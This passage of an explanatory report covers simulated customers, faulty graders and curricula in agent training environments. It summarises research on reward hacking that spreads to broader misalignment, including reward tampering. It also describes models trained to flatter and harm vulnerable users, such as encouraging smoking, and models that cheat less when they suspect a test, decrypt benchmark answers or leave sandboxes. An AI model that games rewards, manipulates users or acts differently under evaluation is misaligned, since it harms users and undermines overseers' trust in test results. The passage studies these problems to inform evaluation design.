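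A simulated customer can also produce realistic success rates through unrealistic behaviour. When the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rates with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. Yet GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for its style of communication. Some of its faults may make the agent's job easier and others harder, so their effects may partly cancel out. A match on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of a match on different ones, as with the fish simulator that fitted its measurements using the wrong coefficients.

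The researchers wrote a prompt, based on their findings, that told GPT-5 mini to behave more like a real customer, and tested it on 50 tasks. Some habits moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the success rates became less realistic. They tried only one prompt with one model, so a better prompt might still work, but the result suggests that engineers can't adjust a simulated customer's habits independently.

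The human comparison is also limited because the participants were mostly English speakers in the United States, playing a role with no real flight or refund at stake. People with their own money at risk might be more impatient or better informed about their orders. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare many agents cheaply, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking holds.

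### Graders that disagree with customers

After each conversation, the participants rated the agent, and Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than the participants' for how human the agent seemed and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again. GPT-5.1 gave slightly lower ratings than the participants for whether the agent had completed the task.

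The automatic grader, which checks the database, gave scores that had almost no relation to the participants' judgement. Participants considered 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the grader failed (a score of 0) to be successful, compared with two thirds of those it passed (a score of 1). They considered the other third of the passed conversations to have failed or only partly succeeded.

The grader may have been right in some of these cases. For example, it should give a 0 for a refund that company rules forbid, even if the customer is delighted. But it also gives a 0 when the agent solves the problem in a valid way that the test's designer didn't foresee, and later audits found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and rewards. An agent trained on this score could score steadily higher without getting any better from the customer's point of view.

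### Faulty environments that teach more than a trick

A language model that exploits its training environment may learn something broader than the bad way of swimming that a robotic fish learns by exploiting its simulator. Researchers call such exploits reward hacking, which means scoring well through a fault in the reward or the environment, for example by making a program's tests pass without making the program work.

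*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) summarises a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which used environments from the company's production training. Reward hacking in those environments led to broader misaligned behaviour, both in safety evaluations and in realistic agent tasks. In an earlier experiment by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), models that learned easy exploits similarly went on to more serious ones, such as tampering with their own reward, without being trained on them. Standard safety training failed to prevent this.

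The 2025 study found several remedies that worked, including more varied safety training and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. This is meant to give the model less reason to associate the exploit with breaking rules. Inoculation prompting changes the wording of the environment and can leave the faulty reward in place, so the behavior that spreads from an exploit seems to depend on the exploit's context as well as the exploit itself. However, both studies used proprietary models and published few training details, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the results or tell how far they apply to other models.

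Eshuijs and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment on 11 openly available models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using three simulated settings. In Therapy Talk, a therapy chatbot talks to people with continuing problems, such as substance abuse. In Action Advice, a general chatbot advises people who are considering something harmful for the first time. In Political Question-Answer, users ask about politics and prefer answers that match their own views.

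Half the users in each setting were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that pleased them at the time but would harm them later. The rest rated replies roughly as a responsible designer would. For each message, the model wrote five replies, and a second language model predicted how satisfied the user would be with each. Training then made the higher-rated replies more likely. A third language model scored how far the replies encouraged harm or, in the political setting, echoed the user's ideology. The main result was the difference in this score between gameable users and the others.

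One model learned to encourage smoking when a 23-year-old wanted approval for taking it up to stay thin. It advised a cautious new parent who asked about smoking to find other ways to manage stress. An average over all users could have hidden this difference.

Larger models exploited gameable users less in Therapy Talk (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in Action Advice (0.81) and politics (0.72). A developer who had tested only one setting might have concluded that larger models are safer or that they are less safe, depending on which setting it was.

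Therapy Talk and Action Advice involve similar conversations, so the researchers changed Action Advice in stages to find out why the results differed. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger models and more harm. Adding a note that certain users were vulnerable had only a small and unreliable further effect. The results came close to those of Therapy Talk only after the researchers also gave both kinds of user the same writing style. Larger models were apparently better at heeding an explicit warning, but also better at detecting from someone's tone that they wanted approval. (The first change also presented the chatbot as a therapist to the model that predicted satisfaction, so part of its effect may have come through the reward.)

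The protection in Therapy Talk came from safety training, not from size alone. Two models with about 7 billion parameters but without instruction and safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which can reinforce only replies the model already produces. If safety training has made harmful replies very rare, they seldom appear among the five replies and so are seldom rewarded.

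This protection can fail without warning. Three sizes of the Qwen1.5 model started with no measurable exploitation in Therapy Talk. In the 4-billion-parameter version, exploitation stayed at that level for the first half of training, then rose sharply and ended higher than in the two smallest versions. Scores on seven existing safety benchmarks also predicted exploitation poorly. The only clear exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, which predicted exploitation well in Action Advice but not in Therapy Talk.

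The earlier test for distinguishing a faulty specification from poor generalisation gives different results for these settings. In Therapy Talk, safe replies, such as asking the user questions, could also earn high ratings, so the reward permitted the intended behaviour. In the political setting, echoing the user's ideology explained most of the reward, so the fault lay more in the specification.

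The three researchers checked the harm scores on 150 replies, and the language model agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with one another. A second language model often disagreed with the predictions of user satisfaction, however, so real people might reward different replies. The results also come from a single training algorithm and from models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Choosing tasks that the agent sometimes completes

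Designers of mock workplaces must also choose which tasks agents practise. Li and colleagues point out that an environment can adjust its difficulty to the agent, whereas a fixed dataset, like a fixed distribution of levels, can't adapt as the model learns.

The value of such adjustment is easy to see in group relative policy optimisation, a common training algorithm that Eshuijs and colleagues also used. The agent attempts the same task G times, and attempt i, with reward rᵢ, receives the weight

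Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the weights are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

For an agent that succeeds with probability p, the chance of a group with mixed results is

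1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With two attempts, this equals 2p(1 − p), twice the learnability score used to choose levels for robots. With more attempts, a wider range of tasks becomes useful.

| Agent's success rate on the task | Learnability | Groups of eight attempts with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 8% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |

At a success rate of 1 per cent, 92 groups in 100 provide no training signal, even though each attempt at an office task may involve a long conversation and many tool calls. DAPO, a variant of the algorithm, therefore discards groups in which every attempt gets the same result and draws other tasks to replace them.

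Faults in the simulated customer and the grader distort such a curriculum, because both affect p. Suppose the agent completes a task 90 per cent of the time with an over-helpful simulated customer but would complete it only half the time with a real one. The curriculum will move on from the task as nearly mastered, although the agent still has a great deal to learn from it.

A faulty grader causes the opposite problem. If an agent can't do a task honestly but finds an exploit in half its attempts, the task has the highest possible learnability, and the curriculum will keep selecting it while the agent perfects the exploit. Training also reinforces rare exploits more strongly. If one attempt in eight succeeds, that success gets a weight of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success when half the attempts succeed. These effects follow from the formulas, and how often they occur in practice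 depends on how many graders have such faults.

Li and colleagues distinguish environments that become harder from those that become more varied. With simulated customers, a generator might match an agent's growing ability by adding more bookings, rules and tools to each task. If every request still comes from a patient customer who states everything clearly, the agent can reach the hardest tasks without ever dealing with a vague or angry customer.

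### When a model suspects a test

Even a realistic mock workplace is a weaker guide to deployment if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an online essay, quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 on this point. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the investigator had linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

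As cheema points out, these figures don't show the direction or size of the effect. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures how often Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheats on a task with an obvious opportunity to do so. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent.

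The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one artificial task, and the author tested only one change to the prompt, chosen as the most informative from an earlier set of tests. But it suggests that Fable 5.2's low rate of cheating on such traps may partly reflect how easy they are to recognise. On a whole set of them, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. However, it also exploited a weak grader on an ordinary programming task, and peralice thinks it does this about as often as Opus 5.5.

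Developers can't measure test awareness just by counting how often a model mentions a test, because Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not always put its awareness into words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

Recognising a test can also distort measures of ability. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, in some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A high score obtained this way is weak evidence of how well the model would search for something that has no answer key.

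A model can also mistake real systems for part of a simulation. In 2026, companies disclosed that agents had left test environments and entered real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in its four cases, a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly offline simulation to the internet.

Testers can check whether a model's behaviour depends on test awareness by running the same task with and without a cue that it is a test, as peralice did. If the behaviour stays the same, the test result is a better guide to deployment. But this check covers only the cues testers think to vary. A model may also recognise a mock workplace by its unusually polite customers, tidy database or tools that never fail, and removing those cues means making the workplace more realistic.
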